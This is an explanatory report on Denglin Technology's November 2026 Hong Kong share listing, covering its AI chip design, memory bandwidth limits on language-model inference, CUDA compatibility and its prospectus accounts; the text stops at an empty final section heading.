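# Denglin Technology's November 2026 share listing in Hong Kong

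## What happened on 10 November 2026, and what does Denglin do?

Suzhou Denglin Technology is a Chinese company that designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 10 November 2026 under the code 9917. Denglin had sold 6,125,000 shares to investors at HK$231 each, the lowest price in its advertised range. The sale raised HK$1.41 billion (about US$180 million) before costs and HK$1.31 billion after them. The first trade was at HK$229. The shares closed at HK$213, 7.8% below the offer price, according to 中金在线's *登临科技募14亿港元首日破发 通富微电光大理财浮亏7.8%* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial portal.

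The Hang Seng Index was up 0.3% that day while Denglin was trading at HK$215, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Jiangsu Xinde Semiconductor Technology, a chip-packaging firm that debuted the same morning, opened 20.5% above its offer price. Denglin's shares later fell further and were at HK$169.2 on 19 November, according to 中金在线's *港股异动* (2026).

### The company

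Four engineers started Denglin in November 2017 with a registered capital of only RMB 250,000. All four had worked at Vivante, which designed graphics processing units (GPUs) small enough to be embedded in a larger chip. Vivante licensed these designs to other chipmakers and did not sell chips itself. 金融界's *登临科技过聆讯，专注于GPU领域，估值约72亿元* (2026) describes the founders' careers, drawing on the listing document. Wang Chenhui, the chairman and chief executive, studied computer science at Shanghai University and wrote software at two other firms before joining Vivante as a senior engineer in 2007. Wang Ping, now chief innovation officer, started at Vivante checking designs for errors and ended as architecture manager. Li Jianwen, the chief strategy officer, was a research director at Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and then Vivante's vice-president for product development. Li also advised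 Northern Light Venture Capital, the investment firm that incubated Denglin. The fourth founder, Wang Zhenyu, has died.

金融界 reports that Denglin was founded in Suzhou, while 杨 (2026) reports in *GPGPU企业登临科技登陆港交所* that its headquarters moved there from Shanghai only in 2024. Both accounts can be right, since a Chinese company may register in one city and run its business from another.

Denglin's first market was the "smart city", where software analyses pictures from street cameras and similar sensors. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, was an important early customer. Smart-city projects accounted for about four-fifths of Denglin's chip sales in 2023. The company has since moved to the enterprise private cloud, which is computing equipment that one organisation runs for its own use. The organisation might, for instance, put questions to a language model without sending its documents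 to an outside provider. In the first four months of 2026, private clouds accounted for 83.0% of chip sales and smart cities for 12.2%.

Some press reports wrongly give those two figures as shares of all revenue. They add up to 95.2%, but chips brought in only 83.2% of revenue in those months, and the rest came from other business such as licensing designs. Private cloud therefore made up about 69% of total revenue. Few of the direct buyers are end users. Denglin sells mostly to equipment makers and to firms that assemble complete systems, for uses that include factory inspection and automatic exam supervision.

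### GPUs and other AI chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, works through varied instructions and decides at each step what comes next. A GPU does a narrower job, applying the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers first built it to draw images, which requires running one calculation for every point on the screen. Cheng's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval* explains that developers later found they could use GPUs for many other problems by rewriting them as operations on large tables of numbers, called matrices. (The news site KrASIA published that article in partnership with Iluvatar CoreX, a competitor of Denglin, but this explanation is not in dispute.) A general-purpose GPU, or GPGPU, is a programmable GPU used for calculation rather than for drawing images.

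AI suits these chips because most of the work inside a neural network is matrix multiplication. One layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and produces a new list in which every entry is a weighted sum:

yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ

The weights w are the model's parameters. If the layer takes in 4,096 numbers and outputs 4,096, it needs about 16.8 million multiplications. Each output can be computed independently of the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute many of them at the same time.

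Training a model means finding good weights for it. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of data. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. Few organisations train large models, because it takes many linked chips and a great deal of money. Inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model, and a company can often do it on a few servers in its own building. Denglin's current chips can do both, but 金融界 describes the KS series, which made up nearly all of Denglin's chip sales in early 2026, as a product for inference.

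Denglin is a fabless company, meaning it owns no factory. Its engineers design the chips using software tools and sometimes ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other firms. A foundry then manufactures the chips on silicon wafers, and a packaging and testing company cuts up the wafers, encloses the chips and discards the faulty ones. This arrangement let Denglin enter the business as a small start-up without paying for a plant. It also leaves the company dependent on the capacity foundries can spare, and capacity for the most advanced manufacturing processes is short in China.

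The main alternative to a GPGPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip with the calculations for one kind of task built into its hardware. Denglin's prospectus, as reported by 金融界, compares the two. The GPGPU can run new kinds of model after a software change and has mature programming tools, but it uses the most energy. The ASIC uses much less energy for the same work, but its functions are fixed and developing one takes a large upfront investment. A third type, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), has circuits that the user can rewire after manufacture, but it has less computing power and its tools are not compatible with the usual GPU software.

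On cost the comparison looks contradictory at first, because it calls the GPGPU cheapest per unit for the same use and the ASIC cheapest in mass production. A simple formula reconciles the two. Let F be the cost of designing a chip, v the cost of making one more copy, and N the number sold. The average cost is then

c = F/N + v.

An ASIC for a single task has a low v, since it carries no circuits that the task does not need, but that one task has to pay for the whole of F. A GPGPU has a higher v and can spread its F over many uses. For any one task, the ASIC becomes the cheaper choice only when N exceeds

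N* = (F_ASIC − F_GPGPU) / (v_GPGPU − v_ASIC),

where F_GPGPU is the part of the GPGPU's design cost that falls on this task. If the dominant type of AI model changes before sales reach N*, the ASIC's maker may never recover the investment. A company that chooses the GPGPU is thus betting that models will keep changing quickly.

The prospectus comes from a GPGPU company, so its comparison with ASICs is not neutral. It also ranks GPGPUs above ASICs in computing power, which is not true in general. Google trains and runs its largest models on ASICs of its own design, and these are programmable enough to handle many kinds of model. According to RFID世界网's *国产GPGPU第三股登临上市* (2026), a trade-press account of the listing, Denglin's own chips combine programmable GPU cores with dedicated AI circuits to come close to an ASIC's energy efficiency.

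### How a Hong Kong share offering works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company first hires one or more banks as sponsors, which examine its business and support its application. Denglin had three sponsors, from the CITIC Securities, CSC Financial and Bank of China groups. The exchange's listing committee then considers the application at a hearing. If the company passes, it can publish a prospectus, the legal document that describes its business, accounts, risks and the terms of the sale.

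The shares on offer are split into two tranches. Members of the public in Hong Kong apply for the retail tranche. The banks sell the international tranche to funds and other large investors, asking each how many shares it would take and at what price. Some large buyers, known as cornerstone investors, commit before the sale opens. They receive a fixed allotment and promise not to sell for a set period, often six months. Denglin reserved 5% of the shares for the retail tranche and advertised a price range of HK$231 to HK$288. It settled on the bottom of that range, which companies usually do because too few large investors were willing to pay more.

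Retail applicants do not know the final price when they apply. 龍旗科技's *全球發售* (2026), the prospectus of another Chinese company that sold shares in Hong Kong in January, sets out the usual procedure: applicants pay the maximum price in advance, the company and the banks agree the final price on a pricing day, and applicants get the difference back if it is lower. 东方财富网's *登临科技-P(09917.HK)拟全球发售612.50万股 10月30日起招股* (2026) gives the payment for one lot of Denglin shares as HK$7,272.61, which is HK$7,200 for 25 shares at the maximum price of HK$288, plus brokerage and levies of about 1%. At the final price of HK$231, the same lot cost HK$5,775 before fees, so each successful applicant for one lot was due a refund of roughly HK$1,440.

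The subscription multiple is the number of shares that investors applied for divided by the number available to them. Denglin's was 2.11 in the retail tranche and 1.34 in the international tranche. Hong Kong media often count only the excess, so Now財經台's *【新股表現】登臨收市低招股價逾7% 芯德半導體高招股價28%* (2026) reports the same retail result as oversubscribed by about one time. If the multiple is below one, some shares are left over, as happened in late October to Suzhou Dongshan Precision Manufacturing, a maker of circuit boards. Retail investors applied for only 0.52 times the shares set aside for them, and the company moved 5.47 million shares to the international tranche, according to The Standard's *China's Dongshan Precision closes slightly lower in Hong Kong debut*.

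Companies usually also give the banks an over-allotment option, which lets them sell extra shares at the start. Denglin's option covers a further 15% of the offer. If the price later drops below the offer price, the banks can buy shares in the market to cover those sales, which gives the price some support.

Once trading begins, buyers and sellers set the share price, so the offer price no longer applies to new buyers. A fall on the first day takes no money from the company, which has already sold its shares. The loss falls on investors who bought in the offering. At HK$213 a share, the holder of one lot of Denglin was down HK$450 on paper.

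### From the last funding round to the first trade

Denglin filed its listing application confidentially. Hong Kong already allowed this for specialist technology companies, the category under which Denglin applied, while most other applicants had to publish their papers at once. 聯合新聞網's *港交所搶新創業開大門 傳申請上市允許「祕密遞表」* (2026) explains that the exception exists because young companies fear early publication would reveal their business secrets to competitors. The draft prospectus of a company that files confidentially becomes public only after the hearing. Outside investors had eleven days between the publication of Denglin's draft, which included its full accounts, and the deadline to apply for shares.

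According to 新京报's *登临科技通过港交所上市聆讯* (2026), Denglin published its post-hearing document on 25 October, which implies that it had already passed its hearing. Several reports say that it passed on that date, but 25 October was a Sunday, so the hearing probably took place some days earlier.

- **January 2026:** Denglin completed its last private funding round, which valued the company at RMB 7.19 billion with the new money included.
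- **27 February:** It filed its listing application with the Hong Kong exchange, a date that became public through 每日经济新闻's *登临科技，港股IPO，获证监会备案* (2026).
- **March:** The press reported the plan to list.
- **25 October:** Denglin published the post-hearing document.
- **30 October:** The prospectus came out and the offer opened. Applications closed on 5 November.
- **6 November:** China's securities regulator posted the filing notice that a mainland company needs for a listing abroad. The notice allowed Denglin to issue up to 11.04 million shares, well above the number it sold, according to 东方财富网's *登临科技港股IPO获中国证监会备案* (2026).
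- **9 November:** Denglin announced the final price and the allotment of shares, as 中金在线's *登临科技-P(09917.HK)香港公开发售获2.11倍认购 11月10日上市* (2026) reported.
- **10 November:** Trading began.

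## How do Denglin's chips work?

All of Denglin's products use versions of one design, which the company calls GPU+ or Minsky. It combines programmable GPU units, units that do only matrix arithmetic, and a store of fast memory on a single chip, according to 东方财富网's *登临科技登陆港交所 国内AI GPGPU市场排名第三* (2026).

### The Minsky architecture

The programmable units can carry out any calculation a developer writes for them. This flexibility uses energy, because the chip has to repeatedly fetch an instruction, find the numbers it applies to and store the result.

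The matrix units, usually called tensor units, avoid most of that overhead. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a matrix is a tensor with two. A typical tensor unit multiplies two small matrices in a single operation. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications but only 512 input numbers, so the chip uses each number 16 times after fetching it once.

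The on-chip memory keeps the numbers being used close to both kinds of unit. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes longer and usually uses far more energy than multiplying it.

On chips of this kind, one layer of a neural network typically runs as follows:

1. Before the model runs, a compiler (a program that translates code into a chip's own instructions) cuts the layer's large matrix of weights into tiles that fit in the on-chip memory.
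2. The chip copies a tile in from the external memory. It can load the next tile while it works on this one.
3. The tensor units multiply the tile by the layer's input and add up the partial results.
4. The programmable units do the remaining work, such as rescaling the results or turning scores into probabilities. They also handle any new type of operation that the tensor units cannot perform.
5. The results stay on the chip as input for the next step if there is room for them.

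RFID世界网 reports that Denglin contrasts this design with a "traditional" GPU that has one mode of calculation and depends on external memory. That contrast is out of date for Nvidia, whose data-centre GPUs have had tensor units since 2017 and also have fast on-chip memory. Chip designers can also license the combination from VeriSilicon (2025), which advertises designs that join GPGPU and AI computing. Any advantage Denglin has must therefore come from how well it has sized and connected the parts.

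### LPDDR and HBM

A language model's weights take up gigabytes, far more than the on-chip memory can hold, so they are stored in separate memory chips. Most makers of large AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. HBM is fast, but it is expensive and requires advanced packaging, and the United States restricts its export to China. Denglin uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which manufacturers can solder onto an ordinary circuit board.

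A processor's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read its memory, equals the number of data wires multiplied by the data rate of each wire. Hardwareluxx's *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger* describes an interface from the design company Cadence that runs current LPDDR5X memory at 10.7 gigabits per second on each of 32 wires, or about 43 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total. Getting more bandwidth requires more interfaces, and each one adds wires to route across the board. Cadence's example system uses 36 interfaces and the newer LPDDR6 memory to reach 3,100 GB/s, and it holds 576 GB.

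LPDDR can therefore reach a high total bandwidth, but only with a great many connections. According to 杨, Denglin has accepted lower bandwidth and relies on the on-chip design to make up for it, as part of a strategy of low cost and energy efficiency for private installations. 北京商报's *登临科技通过聆讯 赴港上市提速* (2026) reports the company's view that its target customers, private-cloud users and edge users (who run AI near the source of the data, for instance beside a camera), care more about energy efficiency, and that supply restrictions have less effect on the products they buy.

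The Chinese company Innosilicon uses more than 112 GB of HBM in its Fenghua No. 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's latest GPU arrives with claims of CUDA compatibility and RT support*. EMSNow's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip, Claims Higher Memory Bandwidth* reports that Dongfang Suanxin, also Chinese, has announced a chip without HBM that the company says reaches 6.4 TB/s. If that chip ships as specified, the lack of HBM will no longer be enough to explain a chip's low bandwidth. Denglin plans to use HBM or a comparable memory in the second phase of its next generation, Minsky IV.

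### How bandwidth limits text generation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to finish one before it can start the next, and for each it must read the model's weights again. For a single user this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ B / W

Here B is the memory bandwidth and W is the number of bytes of weights that the chip reads per token. If a model has 8 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token, W is 8 GB. The smallest documented card in Denglin's KS series, the KS20, has a bandwidth of 102.4 GB/s, so it can generate at most 102.4 / 8 = 12.8 tokens per second with this model.

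The table compares the KS20's bandwidth with the highest in the KS series and with that of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU with HBM. The KS20 figure comes from Denglin's slide presentation *登临科技—国产高性能通用GPU领军者*, hosted by the Chinese operating-system project openKylin. The series maximum comes from RFID世界网. The H200 figure of about 4.8 TB/s follows from EMSNow's statement that 6.4 TB/s is roughly 33% higher.

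| Card | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling at 2 bytes per weight | Ceiling at 1 byte | Ceiling at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS20 | 102.4 | 6.4 tokens/s | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| KS series maximum | 819.2 | 51.2 | 102.4 | 204.8 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 4,800 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |

Real systems run below these upper limits, partly because the chip also has to reread its stored record of the conversation, known as the key-value cache. If K is the size of that record, the ceiling falls to B / (W + K). A typical model of this size might store about 0.13 megabytes per token. After 32,000 tokens, the length of a long report, K is about 4.2 GB and the KS20's ceiling drops from 12.8 to 8.4 tokens per second.

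The KS20 could produce text faster than one person reads, since people read at something like five or six tokens per second. But it would be slow to answer with the many current models that write out a long chain of reasoning first. At one byte per weight, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least six and a half minutes on the KS20, 49 seconds at the KS series maximum and about 8 seconds on the H200.

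The H200 draws up to 700 watts in its standard server version, compared with 25 for the KS20 and at most 130 for the KS series. Memory bandwidth per watt is similar, at 6.3 GB/s for the KS series at its maximum and 6.9 GB/s for the H200. LPDDR gives Denglin cheaper memory and cards that are easier to cool, but on these figures it does not move more data per unit of energy.

### Ways to loosen the limit

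The on-chip memory helps less with generating text than Denglin's description might suggest. It reduces reads from external memory when the chip can use the same numbers many times. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model, has about 25 million weights and performs about 4 billion multiplications per picture, so it uses each weight about 160 times on average. A language model also reuses its weights when it reads a prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. When it generates text for one user, it uses each weight only once per token. The on-chip memory can hold intermediate results, but most of the weights still have to come from external memory.

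Batching, which means generating text for several users at once, brings the reuse back. The chip reads a tile of weights once and applies it to every user's current token. With n users, the total output can rise to

n × B / (W + n × K)

until the arithmetic units become the bottleneck. The KS20 can perform 70 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The example model needs about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so the arithmetic units could keep up with about 4,400 tokens per second. The memory allows 12.8. It would take some 340 simultaneous users to occupy the arithmetic units fully, and even with only 1,000 tokens of conversation each, their records would need about 45 GB. The KS20 has at most 32 GB in all.

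A public cloud service can collect requests from thousands of customers and run them in large batches. A private server in one organisation may have only a few requests at any moment, so it gains less from batching. Its owner also needs less total output, so a slower card may be enough.

Smaller number formats reduce W, as the table shows. Storing each weight in 4 bits (half a byte) instead of 16 makes the ceiling four times as high. It also rounds the weights more coarsely, which can make the model's answers worse.

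Sparse models fit Denglin's hardware best. In a "mixture of experts" (MoE) model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The memory has to hold all the experts, but the chip reads only the selected ones. According to Denglin's presentation, a single KS20 can run an MoE model with 30 billion weights. If such a model uses 3 billion of them per token and stores each in half a byte, it occupies 15 GB, but the chip reads only 1.5 GB per token and can generate at most 68 tokens per second. A model of the same size that used all its weights for each token would be limited to 6.8 tokens per second.

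LPDDR is slow but offers a lot of capacity for its price. That suits an MoE model, which needs a lot of memory but reads only some of its experts for each token. The benefit shrinks when the chip batches requests from different users, because their tokens select different experts and the chip has to read more of them.

### The Goldwasser and KS products

Denglin has sold two families of cards. The first, Goldwasser, had two generations and was designed mainly for image analysis in smart cities. RFID世界网 dates the first Minsky design to 2020, while Peddie, in *Denglin Technology*, puts the release of the first Goldwasser series in autumn 2021. The smallest early models, the UL32 and UL64, drew only 10 to 15 watts, according to Wccftech's *Chinese GPU Maker Receives Investment To Develop OpenCL & CUDA Compatible Chips*. 杨 reports that Denglin expects to end production of Goldwasser in late 2026.

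The KS series uses the third Minsky design. RFID世界网 dates that design to 2024 and 金融界 dates the KS products to 2025, which would be a normal gap between designing a chip and selling it.

The table gives the highest figures for each series, which may come from different cards, followed by the figures for the KS20. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, here on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). TFLOPS means trillions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part, here in a 16-bit format (FP16).

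| Product | INT8 (TOPS) | FP16 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser I | 256 | 64 | 8–64 | 239 | 55 |
| Goldwasser II | 512 | 256 | 32–128 | 192 | 95 |
| KS series | 560 | 280 | 8–128 | 819.2 | 130 |
| KS20 | 70 | 35 | 16 or 32 | 102.4 | 25 (typical) |

Between Goldwasser II and KS, peak arithmetic speed rose by only 9%, while bandwidth more than quadrupled. Arithmetic speed per watt fell from about 5.4 INT8 TOPS to 4.3. These changes make sense if Denglin was redesigning its cards for language models. Goldwasser II had plenty of arithmetic speed for analysing pictures, but its bandwidth would have limited the 8 GB model in the earlier example to at most 24 tokens per second, compared with 102 on KS.

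The KS series' maximum arithmetic and bandwidth figures are also exactly eight times the KS20's, so the largest KS product probably contains eight copies of the same basic unit, either on one chip or spread over several. If it uses several chips, software has to divide a model among them before one user can benefit from the full 819.2 GB/s.

Denglin sells the KS20 for small edge devices. It comes as an ordinary expansion card or in two compact formats used in laptops and industrial computers, and it can run in a fanless case. It can decode up to 60 high-definition video streams at once, a feature inherited from the surveillance business. In its presentation, Denglin also proposes using the chip to inspect factory products, guide drones and draft documents on office PCs. The KS38 appears in the presentation only in a performance comparison, with no memory or power figures.

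### CUDA and Denglin's software

Customers who switch chips also have to move their software. Most AI software for GPUs depends on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming them. CUDA consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns code into instructions for Nvidia chips, and large libraries of ready-made routines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Govt. Funds CUDA-Compatible GPU Startup to Compete Against Nvidia* calls CUDA Nvidia's greatest competitive advantage.

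Customers grow more dependent on Nvidia over time because most of the code their engineers write and test for one Nvidia GPU will run on the next. Nvidia promotes this compatibility as a feature of its newest programming tools, which let developers use the features of later Nvidia chips without rewriting their code. A customer who leaves Nvidia loses that compatibility and may have to rewrite and retest years of work.

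Denglin supplies a set of software called Hamming, which it describes as fully compatible with CUDA and with OpenCL, an open standard for the same purpose. ijiwei, reporting on an early funding round, attributed the compatibility to the hardware itself. According to a short tutorial for the KS20 in Denglin's presentation, a developer installs Denglin's driver and development kit, adds the header files of CUDA 11 (which list the commands a program may use), and then compiles the CUDA source code with Denglin's compiler, dlcc, instead of Nvidia's.

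This compatibility is at the level of source code, so developers can keep a program as written but must recompile it. A compiled program that contains only Nvidia instructions can't be made to run this way. Code closely tuned to Nvidia's hardware may compile correctly but run slowly because the best tile sizes, for example, differ from chip to chip.

The CUDA version also matters. CUDA 11 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since reached version 13.3. The new tools mentioned above arrived with 13.1, so developers who use them could not rely on CUDA 11 headers. Denglin may have updated its kit since it wrote the tutorial, but it will still have to follow a standard that its largest competitor controls. Other Chinese companies, including Innosilicon, also claim CUDA compatibility.

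Many customers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, or vLLM, a program for serving language models to users, and these call the chip's routines for them. Denglin lists support for both. Moving to Denglin's chips is easy for these customers if the company has already adapted every operation their model uses. Hamming also runs with Chinese processors and operating systems, including the LoongArch and SW64 processor designs and the Kylin system, which matters to organisations replacing foreign equipment.

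### How fast are the chips in practice?

Denglin claims two to three times the performance of a leading foreign product and three to four times its energy efficiency. The company's presentation supports the performance claim with a chart comparing the KS38 with an "international mainstream flagship product". The KS38 scores between 2.5 and 3 times as high on ResNet-50, the object detector YOLOv5s and the language model BERT. The chart does not name the rival or give the number format, batch size or power used, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

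The two claims together give a range for the rival's power draw. Energy efficiency is performance divided by power, so the rival's power is the KS38's multiplied by the efficiency ratio and divided by the performance ratio. Denglin's figures put it at one to two times the KS38's power. If the KS38 stays within the series maximum of 130 watts, the rival draws no more than about 260 watts. It is therefore unlikely to be an H200 or a similar data-centre GPU, and more likely to be a smaller or older card.

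The choice of tests also favours Denglin's design. ResNet-50 and YOLOv5s analyse images with small sets of weights that they reuse many times. BERT is a language model, but it reads a whole passage at once rather than writing an answer token by token. None of the three measures text generation for a few users, where LPDDR is weak, although this is a main use of private-cloud servers, a market Denglin now sells to. A buyer would learn more from an independent test of a current language model that reported tokens per second, the number of users and the power drawn.

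## What do Denglin's accounts show?

Denglin's prospectus contains accounts for three full years and for January to April 2026. In those four months, the company earned more revenue than in all of 2025 and nearly broke even. The table gives the main figures in millions of renminbi (RMB). The gross profits come from 东方财富网's *登临科技通过港交所聆讯* (2026) and the other figures from 金融界. Both sources draw on the prospectus.

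| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.9 | 82.6 | 171.3 | 200.4 |
| Gross profit | 9.6 | 41.2 | 84.3 | 102 |
| Gross margin | 34.4% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 50.9% |
| Research spending | 258 | 248 | 238 | 64.9 |
| Net loss | 332 | 297 | 281 | 16.5 |
| Adjusted net result | −278 | −224 | −204 | +20.6 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold, which for Denglin is mainly the cost of having its cards made. Gross margin is this profit as a percentage of revenue. The net result also includes research, sales, administration and other costs. The adjusted result leaves out share-based pay (shares or options staff receive as part of their wages) and other items the company chooses to exclude.

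The losses add up to RMB 926 million, and research accounts for most of them. In 2023 Denglin spent more than nine times its revenue on research. Research spending then fell slightly each year while sales grew, and by early 2026 it was 32.4% of revenue. That was the first period in the table when gross profit exceeded research spending, by RMB 37 million. Denglin's remaining costs, after any other income, were about RMB 54 million, which left the net loss of RMB 16.5 million.

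Large losses are common among young GPU companies. Moore Threads, a larger Chinese competitor, lost about RMB 1.0 billion in 2025 on revenue of RMB 1.5 billion, according to 北京商报. It lost RMB 0.67 for each yuan of revenue, compared with RMB 1.64 at Denglin.

### The 3,355% growth figure

Revenue in January to April 2026 was 3,355.2% higher than in the same months of 2025. The percentage is this large because Denglin had sold almost nothing a year earlier. Growth of 3,355.2% means that revenue became 34.552 times as large, so the earlier figure was

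200.4 / 34.552 = RMB 5.8 million.

The base is so small that one modest order can greatly change the growth rate. If Denglin had sold another RMB 1 million of cards in early 2025, the rate would have been about 2,850%.

Sales had already picked up well before 2026. Revenue was RMB 5.8 million in January to April 2025 and RMB 165.5 million in the rest of that year, or about 20.7 million a month. In January to April 2026 it averaged 50.1 million a month, 2.4 times as much. That is still fast growth, and it is a better guide to the business than the 34-fold increase over the same four months of 2025.

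### Sales and prices of the KS series

The KS cards produced most of this growth. Denglin sold 6,400 of them for RMB 75 million in 2025, then 10,246 for RMB 166 million in the first four months of 2026. The average price per card therefore rose from about RMB 11,700 to about RMB 16,200.

金融界 gives the same two prices as RMB 117,000 and 162,000, both ten times too high. At RMB 162,000 each, 10,246 cards would have brought in RMB 1.66 billion, more than eight times Denglin's total revenue for the period.

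The average price rose by 38%. Denglin may have charged more for the same card, but the average also rises when customers choose larger cards, and cards in the series differ as much as eightfold in speed.

Reports also disagree about what the KS series' 82.9% is a share of. 金融界 says GPGPU product revenue, while 杨 says all revenue. Only the second reading fits the other figures, since 82.9% of RMB 200.4 million is RMB 166 million. GPGPU products made up 83.2% of all revenue, so the KS series accounted for more than 99% of GPGPU revenue. The older Goldwasser cards and any other GPGPU products together brought in about RMB 0.6 million.

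### Why the total margin rose while the KS margin fell

Denglin's gross margin rose from 49.2% in 2025 to 50.9% in early 2026. Over the same period the margin on the KS series fell, which 杨 attributes to competition. The total margin could still rise because it is an average of the margins on each type of business, weighted by revenue. The table shows how the revenue mix changed. Its figures for other chip products are the total minus all the other categories.

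| Source of revenue | 2025 (RMB million) | Share | Jan–Apr 2026 (RMB million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS cards | 75 | 44% | 166 | 83% |
| Other chip products, mainly Goldwasser | 41 | 24% | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Licensing and design services | 55.4 | 32% | 33.7 | 17% |

Licensing was also the business of the founders' old employer, Vivante. A licensed circuit design already exists, so another licence costs Denglin very little. The gross margin on licensing was 95% in 2025. Licensing brought in RMB 32.8 million of the 33.7 million in the last row for 2026.

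These figures allow an estimate of the hardware margin. If licensing again had a 95% margin in early 2026, it contributed RMB 31.1 million of gross profit. The remaining gross profit was then 70.9 million on revenue of 167.6 million, nearly all of it from KS:

70.9 / 167.6 = 42%.

If the licensing margin is between 90% and 100%, the hardware margin would be between 41% and 43%, so the estimate does not depend much on this assumption.

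Since the KS margin had fallen, it must have been above 42% in 2025. KS cards therefore produced at least RMB 32 million of that year's gross profit, leaving at most RMB 53 million from everything else. Licensing and design services would have earned about that much at a 95% margin, and Goldwasser cards would then have earned nothing. So either Denglin sold its Goldwasser cards at close to cost, or a good part of the services revenue came from design work with a much lower margin than licensing, or both.

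By early 2026 Goldwasser and design services had almost disappeared from the accounts. KS and licensing remained, with margins of about 42% and 95%, and their combined average margin was slightly higher than that of the 2025 mix.

The rise in the total margin is therefore a poor guide to how profitable the main product is. On this estimate, a KS card sold in early 2026 cost Denglin roughly RMB 9,300, compared with at most RMB 6,800 in 2025, and unit costs rose faster than prices. Larger cards or more expensive memory chips would explain the higher costs, and competition may have kept Denglin from passing the whole increase on to customers.

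### How solid was the first adjusted profit?

Denglin reported its first adjusted net profit, RMB 20.6 million, for January to April 2026. Under ordinary accounting rules, it lost RMB 16.5 million in the same months. The RMB 37 million difference consists of share-based pay and other items that 金融界 describes as non-cash.

Companies exclude share-based pay because no money leaves the business. This pay still costs shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company each time staff receive new shares. Denglin's exclusions grew from an average of RMB 6.4 million a month in 2025 to RMB 9.3 million in early 2026. An investor who regards shares as part of normal pay has good reason to prefer the net loss as a measure.

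The adjusted profit also depended on licensing, which contributed an estimated RMB 31.1 million of gross profit. Without that contribution, and with all other costs unchanged, Denglin would have made an adjusted loss of about RMB 10.5 million and a larger net loss of about RMB 47.6 million. Even if licensing was much less profitable than in 2025, it would account for the whole adjusted profit at any margin above 63%.

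Licensing income should not be ignored altogether, because customers paid for technology that Denglin owns, and the accounts include the cost of the research that produced it. But licence fees tend to arrive in large, irregular amounts. The prospectus describes technical services as transitional and complementary, and says the company's long-term prospects depend on hardware.

Hardware sales nearly covered the costs by themselves. At a 42% margin, Denglin would have needed about RMB 25 million more in card sales to make up the RMB 10.5 million shortfall. That is about 1,500 KS cards at the average price, or 15% more than it sold. To avoid a net loss without licensing, it would have needed about RMB 113 million more in card sales, an increase of two-thirds.

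Lower research spending also contributed to the adjusted profit. Denglin spent RMB 19.8 million a month on research in 2025 and RMB 16.2 million a month in early 2026. At the 2025 rate, four months of research would have cost about RMB 14.5 million more, enough to remove most of the adjusted profit. The effect would be somewhat smaller if part of that spending was share-based pay, which the adjusted figure excludes. A chip designer's research costs are uneven because first sending a new design to the foundry incurs a large one-off bill, and the four months may have fallen between two such bills. Denglin had 172 research staff, nearly 70% of its workforce, and reported that it had kept all its core researchers.

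Most of the improvement nevertheless came from sales. The net loss was about RMB 77 million smaller than in an average four months of 2025. Gross profit was RMB 74 million higher and research spending RMB 14.5 million lower, while other costs rose by about RMB 11 million.

### Dependence on a few customers

Denglin has always relied on a few buyers. The table combines prospectus figures with the share the company later reported for the first nine months of 2026.

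| Period | Largest customer's share of revenue | Top five customers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37.9% | 98.4% |
| 2024 | 25.7% | 85.1% |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 83.0% |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | 38.0% | 90.4% |
| Jan–Sep 2026 | not disclosed | 68.8% |

From January to April 2026, Denglin's five largest customers bought RMB 181 million of products and services, and all its other customers bought RMB 19 million. Two new customers accounted for 63.7% of revenue, or about RMB 128 million, according to 杨. No customer accounted for more than 38.0%, so each of the two must have contributed at least 25.7%.

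New customers on this scale are evidence of demand for the KS series, but earlier buyers appear to have reduced their orders. Excluding the two new customers, Denglin's revenue was about RMB 73 million, or 18 million a month, down from an average of 20.7 million a month from May to December 2025. An organisation that equips a private server room may not need more cards for years, so Denglin has to keep finding new projects.

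Denglin has more users than direct buyers, because one system integrator may install the cards at dozens of organisations. This makes Denglin less dependent on any single user, but it can lose all of an integrator's projects if that integrator switches to a competitor's chips.

Customer concentration also affects how safely Denglin can extend credit. Denglin normally gives customers 30 days to pay, but major customers get up to 90 days or pay in instalments. The largest customer bought about RMB 76 million in four months. If it spread its purchases evenly and had 90 days to pay, it could owe Denglin about RMB 57 million at a time.

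### The update for January to September

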